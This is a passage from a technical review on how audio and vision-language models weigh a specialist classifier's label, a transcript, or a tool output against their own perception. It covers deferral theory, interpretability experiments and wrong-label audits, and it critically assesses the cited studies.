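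A model usually doesn't know q, either. For a single decision, only its average estimate of q matters, because both sides of the inequality are linear in q. For instance, if a judge thinks a label is equally likely to come from an 80% accurate classifier or from a source that guesses at random among eight emotions, its average estimate is (0.80 + 0.125)/2, or about 0.46. A judge with an unaided accuracy of 0.47 should then trust itself, by a small margin. The prompt gave Gemini no accuracy figure for the classifier, so whether copying was rational depends on what Gemini had reason to believe about it.

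A model may weigh a specialist's label poorly even when it is told how accurate the specialist is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They recorded its confidence and then hid its answer from it. Next they told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other option, and asked for a final answer. They had invented this other model, so they could set its accuracy to any value.

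With only two options, a model should switch to an adviser's answer when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's own confidence. The break-even confidence should therefore be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for advisers who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. Gemma's actual break-even points, where it switched in half of the cases, were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. It switched more readily for more accurate advisers, as it should, but it gave up many answers it should have kept, even when the adviser was right only half the time.

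Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Under opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. The questions tested knowledge rather than perception, but an audio judge given a false label is in much the same position as Gemma with its answer hidden, because it has some evidence of its own but has not committed to an answer.

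A model is surer of some items than of others. If it can tell which ones, it should compare q with its own chance of being right on each item. It can then be more accurate than either source alone. Suppose a judge recognises the emotion with certainty in 39% of clips and guesses in the rest, so its accuracy alone is 47%. If it trusts itself on the clear clips and an 80% accurate specialist on the others, it will be right 88% of the time.

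This version of the rule fits the language results. A judge that is 99.9% sure a clip is in French should reject the label "German" unless it believes the specialist is right more than 99.9% of the time. On emotion, the same assumption that a model is either certain or guessing implies that Audio-Flamingo-3 can recognise the emotion in about 63% of the clips. It answered 38% of the clips correctly despite the false label, so it stayed correct on roughly three fifths of those it could recognise, compared with only about a quarter for Gemini.

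### Learning to defer

A designer with records of both sources can train a model to make this comparison. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called the method learning to defer. It extends rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer at a fixed cost. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the loss of whoever decides next, such as a doctor. The model minimises

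L = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(yᵢ, model's answerᵢ) + sᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, expert's answerᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for case i, ℓ measures error, and sᵢ is 1 if the model passes the case to the expert and 0 if it answers the case itself. Training can change the model's answers and which cases it passes on, but not the expert.

Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

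Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible policy when the aim is simply to make as few errors as possible. If h(x) is the classifier's answer for input x, m the expert's answer, and r(x) equals 1 when the system defers, the expected error is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To minimise it, the system should defer on x when the probability of the likeliest class, given x, is no higher than the probability that the expert is right, given x. This is the comparison of q with a, made for one item at a time, and it requires no assumption about independent or evenly spread errors.

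An error count is hard to optimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag gave the classifier one extra output, "defer", and trained it with the loss

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term of the loss rewards assigning probability to the true class, and the second rewards deferring to the expert, but only on examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss provably leads to the best policy. In a test on small photographs, the expert was a simulated human annotator who was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system reached 96.3% accuracy. The classifier labelled about half of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those.

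Later researchers extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training with many of the resulting losses may not find a model that divides the work with the expert without errors, even when the permitted models include one. Two other papers consider systems that keep learning as cases arrive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a changing set of experts, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers language models and experts who can become overloaded.

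A model that learns to defer is trained on the expert's record, but it decides whether to defer before it receives the expert's answer. The judges in the speech audit were audio-language models that received a label in the prompt, with no record of how accurate its source had been. Such a model can detect that a label is implausible for a particular clip, but it has to guess how far to trust the source.

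### How relative uncertainty predicts the choice

Models without such training still shift between sources in a fairly regular way. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied six open vision-language models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. They gave each model an image and a written claim that contradicted it, and varied the difficulty of the image and the claim separately.

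The questions in their main dataset are about the colour of a shape. The dataset has 400 groups of 14 images that increase in difficulty. The easiest image shows one large shape, and the hardest shows a tiny one among 70 others that partly cover it. The text gives the colour at one of three levels of directness. It may state that the square is blue, that the square has the same colour as a pentagon and the pentagon is blue, or that the square has the colour of some familiar blue object. The false colour given in the text never appears among the other shapes in the image.

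Zhang and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its output, H = −Σ p log p, summed over all the words or word pieces it could produce next. Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one answer, and it rises as the probability spreads. They measured it once with the text alone (Hₜ) and once with the image alone (Hᵥ), and combined the two into a relative uncertainty:

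ΔH = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ)/(Hₜ + Hᵥ)

The value ranges from −2, when the model is uncertain only about the image, to +2, when it is uncertain only about the text. Entropy rose with the designed difficulty in all six models.

Simple counts of how often each model followed the text or the image were confusing. On the same conflicts, the LLaVA models mostly followed the text and the Qwen models leaned towards the image, although the text was the easier source for most of the models. Plotting the choices against ΔH showed that, in every model, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the high-entropy and low-entropy cases separately, and on questions about shape, material, objects and position.

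The curves have a similar shape, but the models follow each source half the time at different values of ΔH. Zhang and colleagues call this value a model's balance point and treat it as a measure of its built-in preference. A negative balance point means that the text must be clearly easier than the image before the model follows both equally often. The Qwen models had negative balance points, and the LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero. Counting how often a model follows the image can give a misleading picture of its preference. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but mainly because more of these images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images, since it kept following them even when the text was considerably easier.

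"Built-in" is probably too strong a word, though. The balance points varied considerably between datasets, so a model's preference on coloured squares may not predict its preference on anything else.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the choice develops inside the network. At each layer, they read off the answer the model would give if processing stopped there, and counted how often it switched between the text's answer and the image's. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched 1.43 times on average in cases close to the balance point and 0.71 times in clearer ones. Switches were few when the text described a different object and so didn't conflict with the image (0.35 on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B). In clear cases, the models settled on an answer in the early or middle layers. These readings describe how the answer forms, but establishing what causes it requires experiments that alter the activations, such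 as patching studies.

The study is considerably limited because its models were small, its conflicts were synthetic, and none of its claims came from a specialist. Entropy is also only a stand-in for confidence, and a model can have low entropy and still be wrong. Because ΔH is a ratio, it can be the same in very different situations. It is −1 when the entropies are 0.02 for the text and 0.06 for the image, and also when they are 0.5 and 1.5, although the model is nearly certain of both answers in the first case.

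A classifier label such as "emotion: calm" leaves hardly any doubt about what it claims, so Hₜ is close to zero and ΔH is close to −2 unless the model's own perception is nearly as certain. This holds whether the classifier is right 80% of the time or 20%, because Hₜ reflects how easily the text yields an answer, not whether the answer is true. If audio judges behave like these vision models, they will copy clear labels when they are unsure and overrule them when they are almost certain. This fits the contrast between emotion and language better than the rule q > a does, and it would mean that the specialist's accuracy hardly affects the decision.

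### Blending the evidence or picking a side

The falling curve could come from a model that always picks the more confident source or from one that adds up the evidence from both. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, compared these possibilities in four small open models. They used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, and weakened the evidence by blurring the image and replacing words in the text at random.

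They predicted the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer as

s = π + βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ

Here π is the model's leaning before it sees any evidence. The terms eₜ and eᵥ are the shifts that the text alone and the image alone produce, and the weights βₜ and βᵥ allow for bias towards one source. With both weights at 1, this is Bayes' rule for independent evidence. The rule q > a is a special case in which the specialist's label adds log[q(K − 1)/(1 − q)] in favour of the class it names, and the model's perception adds log[a(K − 1)/(1 − a)] in favour of the class the model perceives. For q = 0.80, a = 0.47 and K = 8 classes, the label adds 3.3 and perception adds 1.8.

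Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict new cases where both were degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less. These models therefore largely blend the two sources, and an answer that matches the text doesn't imply that the model ignored the image.

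The fitted weights also distinguish strong evidence from a bias towards text or images. On clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because the text states the answer while the image needs interpretation. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave the text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of the image, yet Qwen3.5 still leaned towards the text on the street scenes. A classifier's label is about as explicit as text can be, so a model could favour it over the image for the same reason, without any special trust in classifiers.

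A model that blends two cues can still weight them badly. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models received two slightly different cues to the same quantity, one in words and one as a blurred marker in an image. The ideal weight for each cue depends on how much a model's answers vary when it has only that cue. With variances σₜ² for text and σᵥ² for the image, the image should get a weight of (1/σᵥ²)/(1/σₜ² + 1/σᵥ²). All six models gave the image more weight when its ideal weight was higher, but often not enough. Their average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, against ideal values of 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that read the image worst also fell furthest below their ideal, so they discounted their own perception more than its weakness justified.

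*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), by contrast, reports that the preferred source changes with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the make-up of the evidence, and that no single factor it examined reliably predicts the choice. In the speech audit, GPT-Audio's follow rate likewise depended heavily on where the false reference appeared in the prompt. Barua and colleagues fitted separate weights for each model and dataset, so their formula doesn't rule out such shifts, but it would have to allow for the weights changing with each new prompt layout.

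### Whether copying is an error

If the goal is to give the answer most likely to be correct, a judge that is right 47% of the time on its own does much better by copying a classifier that is right 80% of the time. Madras and colleagues make the related argument that designers should evaluate the whole pipeline, not just the model. By this standard, a wrong-label test is also somewhat unfair, because every label in it is false and no working classifier fails that often. To ignore only the false labels, a judge would have to recognise them, and on emotion it often can't.

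However, copying the specialist's label helps a judge only while the specialist outperforms the judge. On the podcast clips that Bellver-Soler and colleagues used, the same emotion classifier scored below four of six general models. A judge that has learned to copy the classifier will keep copying it on such clips, and no one could tell from its answers that the classifier has become the weaker source.

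Park and colleagues, who want a judge for a different purpose, hold that a trustworthy judge takes the audio as the ground truth and any supplied information as "at most, a hint". On this view the judge provides a second measurement, and a copied verdict is worthless because it adds no information to the specialist's label. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and the judge always repeats it, the label is still 80% likely to be right after the judge's verdict.

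An independent verdict would be much more useful, even from a mediocre judge. If the judge is right 47% of the time and its errors are independent of the classifier's, a label it confirms is 96% likely to be right, and a label it disputes is 70% likely to be right. A judge that is wrong more often than not can therefore be a good check on a much better classifier, provided it doesn't see the label first. Someone who mistakes copied agreement for independent agreement will think the label is 96% likely to be right when the true figure is 80%.

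These two aims conflict whenever the specialist is more accurate than the judge and the judge can't tell which of the specialist's answers are wrong. The judge will then be right most often by repeating the specialist's label, but that is useless as a check. The two sides want different things from the same verdict, so neither has misread the audit.

Copying the classifier's label on clips that the judge recognises clearly is a fault by either standard. It lowers accuracy, since the judge could have corrected some of the classifier's mistakes, and the judge's reading is no longer independent. Gemini seems to have done this on most of the clips it could recognise. But calling this a fault assumes that Gemini was more confident about those clips than about the rest. If it was no more confident in its correct answers than in its guesses, it had no basis for choosing which labels to overrule,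 and always copying was its most accurate policy. Park and colleagues recorded the judges' answers but not their confidence, so the audit doesn't show whether Gemini was more confident about the clips it could recognise.

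## Whether the model fails to perceive or fails to use what it perceives

Park and colleagues explain the copying in their audit by saying that a judge cannot infer the attribute from the audio. This could mean that the information is missing inside the model, or that the model has it and still answers from the text. A better audio encoder would help in the first case but do little in the second.

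### Three meanings of "can perceive"

A model can be said to perceive an attribute in any of these senses:

- **Encoded:** the model's internal activations contain the information.
- **Reportable:** the model gives the right answer when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. Unaided accuracy measures this.
- **Prevailing:** the model still gives the right answer when the prompt contains a false claim.

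The capability-dependent shortcut predicts that a model will overrule false claims about attributes it can report. A model's ability to perceive an attribute has to be tested separately from whether it overrules the claim. Otherwise, every model that copied a label would count as unable to perceive the attribute, and the prediction would be true by definition.

Researchers test whether an attribute is encoded by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does by copying activations from one run into a run with a different input and checking whether the answer changes. Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen input positions to chosen earlier ones, which helps show how information reaches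 the answer.

### Encoded but not reported

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for unused information in four open audio-language models, including Audio-Flamingo-3, one of the judges in the speech audit. Speakers in their recordings say the same or nearly the same words either as a question or a statement, or in one of four emotions. A wrong answer can have three causes. The audio encoder may lose the attribute, the language model may represent the wrong category, or it may represent the right category but not express it in the answer.

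To measure how much the sound contributed to each model's answers, they scored the model with only a transcript, with the recording, and with a transcript plus a written statement of the correct category. They expressed the gain from the recording as a share of the gain from the written statement. At 0%, the recording adds nothing to the transcript, and at 100% it helps as much as the written statement.

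Seven of the eleven usable combinations of model and corpus showed underuse, meaning the right category was readable in the late layers but the answers expressed only part of it. In the most extreme case, a probe could perfectly separate questions from statements in DeSTA2.5-Audio, but the model answered "statement" for every clip unless the text gave the category. Audio-Flamingo-3 reached 92% on the emotions in CREMA-D, 43% on another emotion corpus, VESUS, and 30% on questions and statements. In three other combinations, the internal signal was weak. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal lost much of the emotion information before it reached the language model.

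Peng and Nuchged also changed the activations directly. Adding a vector that points from "neutral" towards "angry" at one late layer raised Qwen2.5-Omni's recognition of angry clips from 37% to 100%. But adding vectors of this kind also made the model misclassify some clips of the opposite class. The results therefore show that the signal can change the model's answer, but they don't show that the model becomes more accurate.

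The 100% mark depends on how readily a model repeats a written statement, so these scores partly measure trust in text. The experiment also included no false claims. Even so, it suggests that a judge with low unaided accuracy at naming emotions may still encode them, so "cannot infer from audio" may be the wrong description.

Adding text can make the underuse worse. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested five audio-language models on recordings of neutral sentences in various emotional tones. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy at naming the emotion fell from 34.0% with the recording alone to 19.8% when it also had the transcript, although the words were already audible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%. No model scored above 35% from audio alone, so weak perception, measured by unaided accuracy, was also part of the problem.

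### Pictures that contradict what the model knows

The best-known version of this argument comes from vision. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open vision-language models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The prompt makes no false claim, so the rival answer, "yellow", comes from what the model learned about bananas in training.

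At each layer, they compared the model's scores for the two colour words. They counted a picture as a success if the visible colour scored higher at the last layer. The seven smaller models succeeded on 58% to 96% of 493 pictures.

In these seven models, every linear probe already had an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The probes were about as confident on failures as on successes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured encoding strength as the distance between the activations for the altered picture and those for a normal one. In each of the ten models, the average distance for successes was within about 20% of that for failures.

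Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated at 0.847 with the final-layer gap between the two colour words and at only 0.198 with encoding strength. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models see well but fail at arbitration. The correlations are weak support for this. Seven models is a small sample, and a success is by definition a positive gap, so models with larger average gaps will almost automatically have more successes. Encoding strength is also hard to compare between models because their activations have very different scales, with averages from 3.8 to 178.6.

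The comparisons within each model are better evidence, but also flawed. InternVL2 succeeded on 58% of pictures by the score comparison, but its accuracy was 83.6% in a later test on part of the same dataset. It may therefore have answered correctly on many of the pictures counted as failures, and it would not be surprising if those were well encoded.

The patching test copied activations at one layer from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Copying every position changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of pictures, depending on the model, while copying only the last position did so in 0% to 1%. Most of the effect came from the positions that hold the image, so the answer depends on what those positions encode. But the test doesn't show how a model settles a conflict between the visible colour and the usual one, because the patch removes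 the conflict by replacing the blue banana with a yellow one inside the model.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to steer three models towards the visible colour by adding vectors to their activations. At the best layer for each model and method, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. InternVL2's largest gain came at its third layer, and it gained almost nothing at the layer where the visible colour usually overtakes the expected one. If strengthening the visual signal early helps at all, encoding strength may matter somewhat more than the correlation of 0.198 suggests.

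Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, sorted individual questions by what happens when a black image replaces the picture. They tested nine vision-language models on 1,000 questions each and used four categories:

| Category | What the model does with the black image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | Statements such as "the image is black" become little or no more likely | 5.6% |
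| Language shortcut | Those statements become more likely, but the answer's probabilities hardly change | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | The probabilities change, but the model still invents an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | The probabilities change, and the model declines to answer or says the image is blank | 47.8% |

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9% because they counted many refusals as invented answers. The term is also loose, since no user expresses an opinion. The proportions vary widely between models. Alibaba's two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98% of cases, while Mistral's Pixtral-12B showed visual sycophancy in 72%. Probes separated black images from real ones almost perfectly in all nine models, but detecting that a picture is missing is much easier than identifying a property of an object in it. Hong and Quan therefore claim only that the models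 detect the missing image.

### Reportable but overruled by text

The colour study and the black-image test contain no false written claim. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a wrong-label test in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. For example, they told the model that the speaker was an adult male when the voice was a woman's, then asked it to listen and name the gender, warning that the description might not match the audio. In other trials, they did the same for emotion, using RAVDESS, and for sarcasm.

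When text and audio conflicted, the models followed the text in 78% of trials on average, or 86% excluding the sarcasm trials. This average doesn't show that they overruled their own perception, because some of them could hardly report these attributes. The table compares each model's unaided accuracy with how often it followed the false text. Guessing would give an accuracy of 12.5% on emotion and 50% on gender.

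| Model | Emotion, audio alone (%) | Emotion, follows text (%) | Gender, audio alone (%) | Gender, follows text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 50.4 | 68.8 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 94.9 |
| Audex | 60.9 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.9 | 78.3 | 56.1 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 13.5 | 93.1 | 51.3 | 96.1 |
| SALMONN | 15.0 | 83.9 | 44.7 | 70.7 |

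The gender results contradict the capability-dependent rule. DeSTA2.5-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Audex identify the speaker's gender very well or almost perfectly, yet follow the false text in about 95% or more of trials. SALMONN, which does no better than guessing, follows it least. On emotion, too, the three more capable models follow the text about as often as the others.

The rates for individual models probably include some trials without audio, which would raise the rates. But this can't explain the result, because in a separate multiple-choice test with both text and audio, Qwen2-Audio followed the false gender 93% of the time.

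In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind for spoken words. He paired 57,602 recordings in eight languages with transcripts that differ from the speech in one detail, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The models had to choose between the two versions. He told them in the prompt that the transcript might be incorrect and that they should answer from what they heard.

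Here, models that were more accurate from audio alone did follow the text less. The calculation used for Gemini's emotion answers in the speech audit can also estimate how much of the copying could be due to failure to recognize the crucial word. If a model with two options either recognizes the word or guesses, and a is its accuracy from audio alone, it fails to recognize the word in a share 2(1 − a) of clips. If it copied the transcript only in those clips, its follow rate would equal that share, which is given in the last column of the table.

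| Model and language | Correct from audio alone (%) | Follows altered transcript (%) | Expected if it copies only what it cannot hear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all | 97.2 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o, all | 92.7 | 23.2 | 14.6 |
| Ultravox, all | 82.2 | 48.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, all | 77.9 | 63.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 97.7 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Chinese | 96.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
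| GPT-4o, English | 96.3 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 86.0 | 42.8 | 28.0 |

Inability to perceive the audio correctly could explain about a third of Gemini's copying and roughly 60% to 75% of the other models'. These figures are on the high side because they include some errors unrelated to hearing. Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, for example, got about a fifth of the questions wrong even when given a correct transcript and no audio.

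Gemini's results by language are the clearest sign that a model's reliance on text depends on more than how well it understands the audio. Gemini was almost as accurate from audio alone in Chinese as in English, but it followed the false transcript nearly four times as often in Chinese. Ultravox also followed the text more in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic than in the European languages. Qwen2-Audio did the opposite, following the text 69.2% of the time in English and 50.4% in Arabic.

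These calculations assume that a model either hears a word or doesn't. A model that weighs its own uncertainty against the transcript's could hear a word fairly well and still defer to an unambiguous transcript. How well it hears would then matter by degree, and the figures in the last column would be too low. But this account makes a weaker claim than the rule that models copy only what they cannot determine, because such a model would also copy claims about words it usually reports correctly.

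Billa also replaced the recording with a transcript by the speech recogniser Whisper, so that the models had to choose between two texts, and kept only the cases in which Whisper had the crucial word right. Gemini then chose the wrong text in 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%, although GPT-4o had done worse than Gemini when one source was audio. Both models could therefore follow the instruction about which source to trust, but they did so much less reliably when that source was audio.

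On the English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the false transcript more often when asked to transcribe the recording before answering (33.0%, up from 19.0%). Transcribing should have helped if the main obstacle were perceiving the audio. Telling Gemini that the transcript was deliberately corrupted cut the rate to 3.8%. Billa takes this as a sign that trust in the text matters more than audio perception. But there were only two options, so Gemini could have used the warning to pick the one the transcript didn't support, without using the audio.

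Together, the gender and transcript experiments rule out inability to perceive as the whole explanation. Models often accept text that contradicts attributes they otherwise report correctly.

### How a false claim reaches the answer

Banerjee and colleagues first screened the models for above-chance accuracy from audio alone, so that they wouldn't mistake missing information for suppressed information. They then traced the process inside Qwen2-Audio, which had the strongest preference for text among the models that passed.

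A linear probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the thirteenth layer of Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder onwards, and the information was still present where the audio enters the language model. Qwen2-Audio can therefore perceive gender in two of the three senses, because it encodes the information and can report it. It fails only when the text misstates the speaker's gender. When Banerjee and colleagues strengthened the audio signal by multiplying its activations by up to five, the model still followed the text, and at the highest setting its accuracy on items without a conflict fell from 100% to 10%.

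They then used attention knockout to weaken the text's influence. In multiple choice, they first stopped the position that produces the answer from attending to the false claim. This had almost no effect, and for emotion the model still followed the text in 98% of trials. The positions that hold the question and the options have already attended to the claim, so the answer position can still get it from them.

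Blocking every position after the claim from reading it reduced text-following from 98% to 15% for emotion and from 93% to 28% for gender. But accuracy on items where the text and the voice agreed also fell, from 100% to 37% for emotion and to 80% for gender. A broad enough block therefore also works in multiple choice, though with a considerable loss of accuracy, whereas Banerjee and colleagues describe the repair as working only in free-form answers.

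The free-form version, in which the model described the speaker in its own words and the block applied only to the middle layers, was less damaging. Accuracy on items without a conflict rose slightly. The share of answers naming the false emotion fell from 100% to 38%, and the share naming the false gender fell from 100% to 43%. Blocking the late layers didn't reduce text-following, so the claim seems to spread in the middle layers. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the emotion figure was 21% to 57%.

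The emotion result suggests that the block allowed the voice to influence the model's answers again. Qwen2-Audio now named the true emotion in 50% of answers, close to the 54% it achieves with no claim in the prompt. It named the true gender in only 57% of answers, compared with 99% with no claim, and 57% is hard to distinguish from guessing between two options. The block evidently weakened the effect of the false claim about gender, but it didn't restore the model's normal use of the voice.

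### Whether the same holds for a classifier's label

None of these experiments attributed the rival claim to a classifier. In the colour study it was the model's own expectation, in Billa's it was a transcript, and in the gender trials it was an unattributed statement. That statement is the closest to a specialist signal, because it names the target attribute directly. Adding "according to the classifier" could make it more or less persuasive. The speech audit doesn't show which, because its specialist labels and reference answers differed in format as well as in apparent source.

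The audit's judges may have rejected false language labels by reading the transcript in the blueprint. Billa's comparison of two written sources supports this explanation, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o almost always resolved conflicts between two texts correctly. The judges may have accepted the false gender claims because no other text contradicted them.

This can't fully explain the audit, though. In its reference test, the judges received the audio with a false claim about its language, apparently without a transcript to check the claim against. Gemini-3-Flash ignored the claim, but Audio-Flamingo-3 often repeated it, even though its unaided accuracy was near-perfect. So some judges can reject a false written claim using only the audio, but a judge with high unaided accuracy may still repeat one.

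The evidence about internal processing is narrower still. The knockout results come from one model with seven billion parameters, and Banerjee and colleagues report probe results only for gender. No one has shown whether Gemini-3-Flash encodes the correct emotion in the clips where it repeats a false label, and outside researchers cannot access its activations. Audio-Flamingo-3 and Voxtral have open weights, so researchers could train probes on the audit's clips to check whether these judges still encode the correct emotion when they give the false one.

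## Detector outputs, file metadata, reference answers and retrieved text

Agents that answer questions about images also often get a specialist signal by calling an object detector. Models receive claims from other sources too, such as the location data in a photo file, the reference answer supplied to a grader, or a document that a search returns. These cases can test the capability-dependent shortcut only if the experimenters also measured what the model could do without the claim, and several did not.

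### Tool outputs that replace a correct answer

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-30B, an open vision-language model, and alternates written reasoning with calls to six tools, including text recognition, object detection and depth estimation. The object detector returns the image with boxes around what it found, plus the coordinates. The agent can in principle check the boxes against the original image, which it still has.

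The experimenters made the agent commit to an answer before and after every call. Across 15,782 calls on five benchmarks, 11.8% of calls changed a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% did the reverse. The rest did not change whether the answer was right.

To find out how much of the harm came from faulty tools, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and had a vision-language model compare each tool's output with the picture. The model judged 802 of the outputs checkable. In 309 of those cases, the output was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 (13.9%). They suggest that the agent sometimes trusts a tool over its own correct reading of the picture.

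They call the figure a rough estimate. Two runs of the annotating model disagreed on 35% of the judgments about whether the output was checkable or correct. The 309 cases also make up 39% of the 802, so either the tools fail very often on these pictures or the annotator was too strict.

A bigger problem is that wrong tool outputs weren't compared with correct ones. Since 9.9% of all calls turned a right answer wrong, the rate among calls that started from a right answer must be higher. If the agent was right before about 71% of its calls, which is close to its final accuracy, the rate is 9.9/0.71, or 13.9%. On that assumption, wrong outputs turned right answers wrong no more often than tool outputs in general, and some of the switches may have happened only because the agent's answer is unstable when its context changes.

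The agent's answers before each tool call do not measure its unaided accuracy. It made 2.73 calls per question on average, so an earlier tool may already have influenced the answer.

A more controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues gives much stronger evidence of deference. They chose labelled objects that were present in photographs from the Visual Genome dataset. In place of a real detector's output, they inserted a written message that the detector had either found the object with high confidence or found no such object. When asked whether the object was visible, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.993 after the true message and 0.142 after the false one. Instructing the model to distrust tool outputs that contradict the picture raised the average after the false message to 0.461.

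This is close to a wrong-label test with a specialist signal. Every run included a message, so the model's unaided accuracy is unknown, and the 0.993 comes from a condition in which the message revealed the answer. But the objects belonged to everyday categories that vision-language models usually recognise well. If the model had copied the false message only for objects it could not see, it would have had to miss more than four fifths of the objects. The model much more likely accepted the false message about many objects it could see.

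### How ToolGate decides which calls to allow

*ToolGate*'s remedy is a small classifier that estimates whether each tool call the agent proposes is worth making before the tool runs. If the estimate is below 0.5, the call is skipped, and the agent receives a fixed message saying so and continues.

The classifier takes a text record of the episode so far, containing the question, the agent's earlier reasoning, its earlier calls and their outputs, and the pending call. A ready-made language encoder converts this text into 384 numbers. Nine more numbers represent the current step, whether this is the first call, whether the same tool has already run, and which of the six tools the agent is about to call. Logistic regression combines all 393 numbers into one probability.

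Ideally, the gate would compare the agent's chance of a correct final answer with and without the call:

value of the call = Pr(correct | run the tool) − Pr(correct | skip it)

No log contains both outcomes for the same call, so Liu and colleagues trained the gate on a substitute. They counted a call as useful only if it corrected a wrong answer and the agent's final answer was right. This treats calls as useless if their benefit came several steps later.

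The gate mainly reduces the agent's running cost. When it was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, running cost fell by a third and calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.02, while average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5%. When it was trained on other data, accuracy rose only to 71.2%. On a larger model with 235 billion parameters, training the gate on other data left accuracy almost unchanged, and training it on the same benchmarks lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

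It also never receives the picture, so it cannot determine whether the agent sees the answer. A version given only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.1%, so most of the gain came from blocking the less useful tools.

The agent was worse than the gate at judging when it needed help. When Liu and colleagues asked it to estimate whether a tool was worthwhile, it made 5.88 tool calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%. A model needs some indication of where its own perception is weak if it is to copy a specialist only in those cases. This agent apparently had little, although a different prompt might have worked better.

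### Models that resist a correct detector

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite failure. They collected 118 pictures of familiar objects and removed a part of each object, such as an aeroplane's engines, mostly with an AI image editor. People then checked that each edit looked natural. Ten large vision-language models had to classify the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

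On some trials, the models also received the result of a simulated object detector. The detector always reported the missing part as undetected, with low confidence, so it was always right. The models saw this result either before their first answer or after it, and in the second case they had to answer again. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Model | Original picture (%) | Edited, no detector (%) | Edited, detector before answer (%) | Edited, detector after answer (%) |
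|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
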